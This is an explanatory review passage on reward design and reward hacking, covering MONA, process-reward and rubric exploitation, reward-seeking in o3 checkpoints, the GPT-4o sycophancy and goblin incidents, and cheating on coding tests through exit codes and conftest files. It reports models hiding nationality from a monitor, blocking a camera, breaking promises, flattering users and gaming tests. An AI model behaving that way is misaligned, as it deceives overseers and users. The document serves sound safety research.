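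In *Reward Machines*, the derived rewards helped ordinary Q-learning in grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous positions. The paper's most reliable method added no reward. After each move, the program worked out what would have happened if the agent had been at each stage of the machine and trained it on all of those cases, so an agent that reached the door too early still learned the way there. Another method rewarded the agent for completing each stage as quickly as possible. It learned fast, but rewarding sensible steps separately changed the task, and the agent often settled on a worse policy, such as going to the nearest coffee machine when a more distant one was on a better route to the office.

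A reward machine also needs a way to detect events. If the key has to be recognised from camera images, the rule is readable but the reward depends on a learned model. Parac and colleagues handle unreliable detection by averaging the potential over the stages the agent might be in. If the detector gives a 65% chance that the agent has just picked up the key, the expected potential is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65, and the shaping reward is 0.9 × 1.65 − 1 = 0.485, instead of the 0.8 it would be if the pickup were certain. Their system also learned the reward machine from noisy records, and it performed about as well as systems with hand-written machines.

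### Approval without later results

Even if people can judge every step, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits early steps with the rewards that follow. An agent can therefore learn a step that looks harmless because it makes a later score easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this incentive. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

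- ordinary training maximises r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- MONA maximises r₁ + approval₁ at the first step, r₂ + approval₂ at the second, and so on

Under MONA, unlike under potential-based shaping, no later penalty cancels the reward for an approved step, so the overseer's judgement becomes part of the objective. This suits people who want to use the reward to specify which steps they approve of.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough ones or all of the easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the model for writing tests using only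 the tests' score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing easier ones. In the actual experiment, with ten runs per method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards than MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, but the model was supposed to ignore nationality. It first rewrote each application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. Under ordinary training, a monitor checking the rewritten text found almost nothing, yet changing an applicant's nationality changed many decisions. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more doubt.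 MONA models didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

In a third, simpler environment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while with MONA it pushed in one.

The result depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues also had a fixed model finish each loan decision and used the outcome as the approval score. The hidden signals returned, because a rewrite that steered the fixed model earned more approval. Step labels based on completed solutions have the same weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues rule them out for MONA.

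An agent trained with MONA learns only plans that an overseer can recognise as good, so it will miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts at first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have found it. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The language-model experiments had only two steps each, and in the coding experiment the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for more capable ones.

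### Training against a learned step scorer

Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models by using them as the only source of reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with rewards from one of two published scorers. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The Qwen scorer scores each step for errors, so they used its lowest score.

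| | Skywork scorer | Qwen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reached | above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Correct answers | 3–4% at best | 0% |
| What the model learned to write | elaborate but flawed solutions | one sentence with no mathematics |

With the Qwen scorer, the model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which received a perfect score because it contains no error. With the Skywork scorer, the average reward on new problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. When the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had come from the wording.

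Simpler checks had given little warning of this. Rewording ordinary solutions usually changed either scorer's output by less than 0.1, which suggested that style had little effect on either score. The Qwen scorer was the one that failed completely in training, yet it had resisted an attack that added 100 specially chosen tokens to wrong solutions. The same attack raised the small Skywork scorer's average on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92.

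The experiment was a severe test because the problems were far too hard for the model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and no part of the reward checked the final answer. It shows how far a score can drift from correctness when nothing else constrains it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a less obvious failure, in which models learn to write "convincing but disconnected" steps that have no bearing on the answer.

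One proposed remedy changes how the trainer combines step scores. Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who blame much of the problem on adding up the scores and use the lowest future score instead. If good steps score 0.9 and wrong steps score 0.1, a solution with three good steps totals 2.7, while one with nine good steps and one wrong step totals 8.2. Using the lowest score ranks the first solution higher, at 0.9 against 0.1. This removes the incentive to pad a solution, but it can't be enough on its own, because the model that collapsed to writing one empty sentence was already trained on the lowest score.

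Rewarding reasoning can also make it a worse record of what the model is doing. The survey cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for undesirable reasoning taught models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking text. The loan model similarly learned to pass on nationality through its tone.

### Readable criteria that mislead

A rubric's criteria stay readable however the judge works, so rubrics are a better test of whether approved steps make intent clearer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three graders rejected.

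| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training, most of the credit the model was learning to earn from the weak judge was undeserved. The judges made three main kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it only implied the required point, or when it made a different point on the same topic. Both judges made these mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

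The strong judge applied the rubrics fairly well, but the medical model trained with it still got worse in important ways. The three more capable models rated the trained model's responses higher than the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the original's higher on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

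One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' total weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. A reader who went through the criteria one at a time would probably have agreed with most of them. Adding up the weights would have given a better forecast, because the totals favour long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They also had only one training run per set-up and used other models' opinions as their standard of quality.

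Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern on questions unlike those used in training. Every 20 steps, they scored a medical model's responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, its scores would have been higher, but the stronger judge's scores would not have fallen.

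### Repairs, and whether every added part adds risk

As a remedy, Yang, Guo and colleagues tested leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All the responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score for the largest model late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria left out, against 50.4% with the full rubric. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

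Near-duplicate criteria weaken this remedy. If two criteria reward the same thing and the trainer drops each with a probability of 0.5, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Dropping them as a pair raises this to half, and doing so improved the results further. The rewarded list changes at every step, but an overseer can still read the full rubric to see what is being rewarded, because random omission doesn't favour any criterion on average.

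Other researchers work on the rubric or the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the criteria before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to see when a model begins to exploit them and to test whether an automatic detector catches the exploitation.

A trainer can also make step rewards conditional on the result, as Xiaomi did when it gave failed attempts zero regardless of their quality scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for code generation that makes the reward for reasoning depend on running the program. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, add a bonus for solutions that differ from the model's other attempts, but only if the answer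 is correct. They present the bonus as potential-based and therefore safe. But the potential doesn't return to 0 when an answer is finished, so the usual guarantee doesn't hold. The protection comes instead from requiring a correct answer, since an original but wrong solution earns nothing.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey that every added shaping component gives the policy another thing to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they have fewer parts. Rubrics partly support this warning, since those that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per prompt, and the judge could score any of them wrongly. But the number of parts is a poor measure of the risk. The weak and strong judges used the same criteria, yet the number of undeserved credits they gave differed about sevenfold. Outcome rewards can also have many parts, such as the tests in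 a suite.

Some of the harm also came from criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, which would make the rubric longer. Whether they also made it harder to exploit would depend on how well the judge could recognise false or irrelevant claims, which is more difficult than checking whether a response mentions an ambulance.

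## The view that a reward's text says little about what is learned

A system may not learn to pursue what its reward describes, though most people who argue over shaped rewards, outcome rewards and rubrics assume it will. In an experiment published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

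The reward for collecting the coin was sparse, correct and one line long, yet someone reading it would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Over 1,000 training levels with the coin on the right, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right both collect 1,000 coins, so nothing in training separated the two goals. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that the designer didn't intend. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied it across more than 100 training pipelines and 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove the agents' behaviour.

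On this view, a reward only selects among the behaviours a learner happens to try, and many different goals could produce the behaviour it selects. Reading the reward's formula more closely therefore doesn't show which goal was learned, whether the reward is sparse or dense.

### Reward as reinforcement

The best-known statement of the view is Turner's (2022) essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever computations led to the action. Early on, those computations are about rubbish, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". Later the robot may work out that the button causes the updates. It could then seize the button, but its training has never reinforced a decision made for the sake of the button. If it also predicts that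 pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer puts rubbish away, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner concludes that trained agents will not usually be "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He also argues that designers are wrong to describe reward as a rating of how good an outcome is, and says that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". He names reward shaping as the most prominent exception to this way of thinking, since designers already treat a shaping bonus as a training tool. On this account the task reward is a training tool too, so a reader who separates it from the shaping bonus learns less about the agent than defenders of potential-based shaping suppose.

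Turner argues that training selects for seeking anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for seeking reward. This answers the objection that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours seeking the goal or red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such.

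Another objection is based on theorems that guarantee that certain algorithms find an optimal policy. Suppose the corridor continued to the left of state 0, and entering state −20 gave a reward of 100. From state 0, that reward is worth 100 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5, compared with 0.729 for the goal on the right. Value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of every state, would find the larger reward. An agent that learned only from its own moves might reach the right-hand goal first, keep walking right, and never find the larger reward. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The guarantee for potential-based shaping has the same limit because it also concerns optimal policies.

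### Traits that the grader never checks

Training can also strengthen habits that play no part in earning the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes between generations. The equation's selection term is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

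In the earlier example of 16 answers, GRPO gave each of the 4 right answers an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose that six of the answers, three right and three wrong, begin by restating the question. Their average advantage is +0.58, while the other ten, with only one right answer, average −0.35. Training will therefore tend to make restating the question more common, even though the grader checks only the final result.

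*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports the same effect in a simulation with a small table of possible actions. A trait that was absent from the reward function became more common when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The trait could not spread or decline if no action displayed it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which policies and motivations the reward ever evaluates. Predicting the result of training therefore requires knowing what the model tries and which traits accompany high reward, and the reward's text contains neither.

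### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner concedes that training on a broad set of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking would help with both mazes and sonnets, while a habit specific to mazes would help only with mazes. He also leaves open what happens when the learner starts out as a pretrained language model. Both conditions now hold, because developers train pretrained language models on many kinds of graded task.

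Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, looked for such an effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Observing a model in ordinary use can't show how reward-seeking it is, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's wishes behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

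The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party liked and not how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't simply imitate an example. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated a gap for each style:

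gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses the style when the other party prefers it)

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers included an opposing party because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume users shared it and adopt the style to please them.

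They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They trained one copy of each checkpoint for every combination of six pairings, three features of coding style and two directions, which made 36 copies per checkpoint and 144 in all. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints for every pairing that included the grader. It changed comparatively little for the others, which suggests that the models hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on some other tests.

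The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

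| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it more honest. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

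To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one cheating model and from 2 to 15 in another. They also examined other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate. But the evidence comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the model or how its developers train it.

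These results don't refute Turner's central claim, which was about agents that value reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pursues the grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Cheating on tests also doesn't prove that a model is thinking about its grader, since it may just have a habit of skipping difficult tests. But the o3 results weaken Turner's practical advice to stop worrying about whether an objective would be safe to maximise, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without treating reward as its ultimate goal.

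### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) proposes a formal account of why some traits spread during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to design remedies that address the cause. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, offers the hypothesis that one such pressure is the diversity of training environments, with reward-seeking more likely to emerge as diversity increases.

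Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. In a single coding environment, it can spend all of them refining a trick that works only there. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, it has only 100 to refine each local trick. But it could still use all 10,000 to get better at working out what a grader checks, provided that what it learns in one environment carries over to the next.

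*Physics of RL* separates three conditions behind this reasoning. Thinking about the grader might earn more reward from the start, the model might improve at it faster than at ordinary problem-solving, or the skill might transfer better between environments. In simulations where reward-seeking had an initial advantage, it could come to dominate from a very low starting frequency if there were enough environments. Each tenfold drop in that frequency multiplied the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor.

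The toy model classifies every attempt as reward-seeking or not, and assumes that practice at one doesn't improve the other. *Physics of RL* calls such assumptions strong and unrealistic. A reader commenting on it adds that arithmetic also transfers widely but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Variety may therefore favour many kinds of general skill, and whether it favours reward-seeking depends on how much reward-seeking helps.

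Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training environments, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, may fail against reward-seeking. Placing the coin at random would stop an agent from succeeding just by running right. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one with the goals the developer intended, so adding environments doesn't penalise it.

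### What reward-seeking would mean for legibility

If models learn to predict their graders, a reward's actual content matters more and its stated intent matters less. For example, a rubric may list advice to call an ambulance as a criterion, but if the judge also gives credit for a vague hint, a reward-seeking model that notices this has reason to give only the hint. In one of the selected transcripts that Højmark and colleagues published, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

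An overseer would then need to read the program or model that computes the score, along with any description of its purpose. Even that might not be enough, because the trained model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. In the promise experiment, OpenAI's grader stayed the same, but invented documents about it changed the late checkpoint's rate of promise-breaking by 78 points.

Reward-seeking could also make good behaviour easier to get while a good grader is present. The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one (9% against 24%) when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Potential-based shaping would suit a reward-seeker too, because a policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the task reward. The danger is in situations that no grader covers, or where the model expects the grader to miss something. *Physics of RL* notes that a reward-seeker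 might still behave well there if it considered what a good grader would reward.

### Correcting a system's desires too little or too much

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, offers a way to relate CoinRun to reward hacking. The essay considers a hypothetical future AI that has one learning algorithm for how the world works and another for what to want. The second algorithm gradually adjusts, or "sculpts", the system's desires to match the reward function. If the adjustment stops too soon, the system may be left with a desire that coincided with the reward during training, such as a desire to run right. If it continues long enough, the desires come to match the reward's mistakes too. For example, a system with human feedback in its reward might force people to give it positive feedback.

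Byrnes sees one advantage in the second case, which is that people can read the reward function and work out which strategies would score highly, at least among those they can think of. A system that has had too little correction is harder to predict, because its desires depend on the order in which it acquired them, the training environment and perhaps even the random seed.

The contrast suggests that dense rewards push a system towards the second case, since they correct it more often. Suppose that in one CoinRun level the coin is three squares to the agent's left. Under the original reward, an agent that runs right earns 0, as it would for any other failure. If the designer adds a potential equal to minus the distance to the coin, with no discounting, every step to the right earns −1 and the agent learns of its mistake at once. But if the coin is on the right in every level, the added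 reward is positive for each step to the right. A dense reward therefore corrects a misdirected goal faster only when the training includes situations that expose the error.

Frequent correction also teaches an agent the reward's errors. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for each step right, an agent will reach the goal if training ends while it is still walking right, but will turn back at state 3 if it trains until its policy is optimal. The reward's text therefore probably predicts behaviour better when the reward is dense and training is long, which is also when mistakes in the reward do the most harm.

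Stopping early is not a reliable fix, because the desire the designer wants may not form first. Byrnes expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people show annoyance when they catch a deception. Byrnes instead explores ways to block some changes to a system's desires while allowing others, but doesn't claim to have a solution.

### Inspecting the trained system

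Overseers who accept this view would spend less time on the reward and more on the system it produces. They would test an agent in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions, such as levels with the coin on the left. They would also track which habits accompany high scores during training. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training as well as after deployment. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing models by the computations that influence their actions, because this might make models easier to understand and predict. In Betley's account, training can strengthen or weaken these computations.

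*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that an overseer might ask about a model, such as whether it has an objective that it wouldn't disclose. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, plans to train an AI system to turn these questions into experiments that people can check by running code. One example experiment tests for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance). A program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation. Another model rates the replies from 0 to 10, and the program flags the tasks if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

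Tests of a trained model have their own weakness, because a reward-seeking model may treat the test as another grader. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model had to choose between users' preferences and a grader's, and it reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Partly to avoid this problem, the researchers put beliefs into the models through training rather than through the prompt.

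Defenders of readable rewards can reply that people can check a reward before training begins. A reviewer can find the loop in the corridor's bonus with a few lines of arithmetic, and the designer can fix it before any agent learns it. An overseer who relies on inspecting the trained system must wait until training has shaped its behaviour, and must repeat the inspection as training changes it. Early checks can also cover more than the reward's text. CoinRun's reward contained no error, but a reviewer who also looked at the training levels could have noticed that the coin never moved.

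## Whether shaped rewards go wrong more often than sparse ones

Researchers disagree about whether shaped or sparse rewards fail more often. Yang, Jiang and colleagues advise extra caution with shaping, because each added component gives a model something else to exploit. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes the usual belief as being that rewarding the process leaves a model less room to cheat.

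An added hint wasn't always at fault in the best-known failures, though they seem to count against shaping because the agents went round in circles collecting bonuses. Sometimes the test of success was wrong, and sometimes the designer left out something that mattered. One way to tell these causes apart is to delete the suspect part of the reward and see whether the rest still describes the task.

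### A bicycle, a boat and a Lego block

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away. A lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduces the problem to a line of four positions and a goal. The agent loses 1 for each move, gets 100 for reaching the goal, and gets an extra 3 for each move towards it. Without discounting, the agent can get more reward by going back and forth than by finishing, as in the corridor. Removing the extra 3 makes the shortest route best again.

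The CoastRunners boat is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play this racing game with the score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

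DeepMind's 2020 article *Specification Gaming* treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. By OpenAI's account, though, the score was the whole reward, not an addition to a reward for finishing, and the company had assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Without the targets there would be no reward left, so the boat race fits better among the cases where the designer left something out of the reward. The case is still relevant to learnability. OpenAI notes that designers often fall back on imperfect proxies that are easy to measure, and a reward for finishing alone would have given an untrained agent very little to learn from.

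In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) studied grasping and stacking. In one task, the agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to *Specification Gaming*, the agent was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face while it wasn't touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping the red block raises its bottom face as high as stacking it does, so both earn the same reward.

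This fault was in the test of success. The article suggests also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. A sparser reward wouldn't have helped, because a rule that gave a reward of 1 when the bottom face was one block high, and 0 otherwise, would have rewarded the flip too.

Some failures come from flaws in the simulator rather than the reward's wording. *Specification Gaming* also describes a simulated robot that was meant to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the faulty physics allowed. Of the three historical cases, only the bicycle is a clear failure of shaping.

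### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update that led to the sycophancy added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy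 in check. The company thought the clicks had probably amplified the problem, because user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A new signal can do this even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the new signal, users' clicks, gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on clicks | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
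|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer gets the higher reward once the primary signal has less than two-thirds of the weight. As with the corridor's bonus, the danger depends on the size of the added term, so a list of the signals without their weights wouldn't show it.

An added signal was at least partly at fault, so the case supports the warning about extra components. But the clicks measured something OpenAI wanted, which was for users to like the answers, rather than hinting at how to reach some other goal. They also applied to whole answers, not steps. A reward can therefore be sparse in time and still have several parts that compete.

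OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. The company measured clicks, among other things, in small-scale trials with users, and the results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

### How a reward for nerdiness spread goblins

A failure a year later did less harm and left much clearer evidence of its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

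The first clue came in November 2025, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time. After another increase with GPT-5.4, a second investigation found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response without that personality.

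The personality's instructions called for playful language, which partly explained the pattern. To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to outputs with the creature words.

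That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the preference was. But some algorithms can turn even a small preference into a strong training signal. Suppose that in a GRPO group of 16 equally good answers, the 4 that mention a goblin score 0.72 and the other 12 score 0.70. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if 4 right answers had scored 1 and 12 wrong ones had scored 0. In practice, answers also differ in other ways, which would weaken the effect.

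OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit of mentioning creatures spread beyond them. The company tracked creature words during training and found that as mentions increased with the instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if the rate had tripled from 3% to 9% with the instructions, it might have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% without them.

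The habit also spread through reused text. Developers often use outputs from reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so a model can pick up a habit that is no longer rewarded. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

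OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress these mentions.

The Nerdy reward doesn't fit neatly into the category of hints either. OpenAI wanted the personality for its own sake, and without that reward the other rewards would not have encouraged it. The fault was in how the reward measured nerdiness, because it scored creature words higher. This differs from the hitchhiking traits described earlier, which spread even though the grader ignores them. Someone who read only the reward's purpose would have expected playful language, but probably not goblins in particular.

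### Cheating on pass/fail tests

Rewards with no shaping also fail. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models with rewards that they could earn by cheating on visible tests, and separately tracked a true reward for solving the task. Cheating began when the true reward levelled off in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and as the true reward fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Some other models didn't learn to cheat.

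The timing in the first two suggests that a model starts cheating once it stops improving honestly, because cheating is then the easiest way to earn more reward. The trained models also cheated on other programming problems, though less often on LeetCode than on HumanEval, an easier benchmark. *Countdown-Code* suggests that this is because the harder problems made cheating more difficult.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) documents two tricks on difficult competition problems with at most ten tests each. The reward combined the test results with a score for the format of the reasoning. One trick exploits the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes to indicate success or failure. A program can stop early and return the code for success before any test has failed. The other trick uses conftest, a settings file that the testing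 software loads automatically, which can change how the software reports results.

The researchers randomly chose 200 examples of each trick that their criterion had labelled as hacks, inspected all 400 by hand, and found that every one was a real hack. The criterion's rate of false alarms is therefore probably below 1%, although this check doesn't measure how many hacks the criterion missed. The paper is also a poor guide to how often hacking arises in ordinary training, because some experiments relied on prompts and others first trained the models on synthetic documents.

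In both papers the fault was in the test of success, which the cheating passed, so deleting a hint wouldn't have helped. The test-suite audits described earlier found similar weaknesses in many coding tasks.

### Why a list of failures can't give a rate

By 2020 *Specification Gaming* had collected around 60 examples of systems that satisfied an objective's wording but not its purpose. Even a much longer list couldn't show whether shaped or sparse rewards fail more often, because nobody has counted the training runs that went well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs with shaped rewards fail, and 20 of 200 runs with sparse rewards fail. A list of these failures would contain more than twice as many from shaped rewards, even though shaped rewards fail half as often, at 5% rather than 10%.

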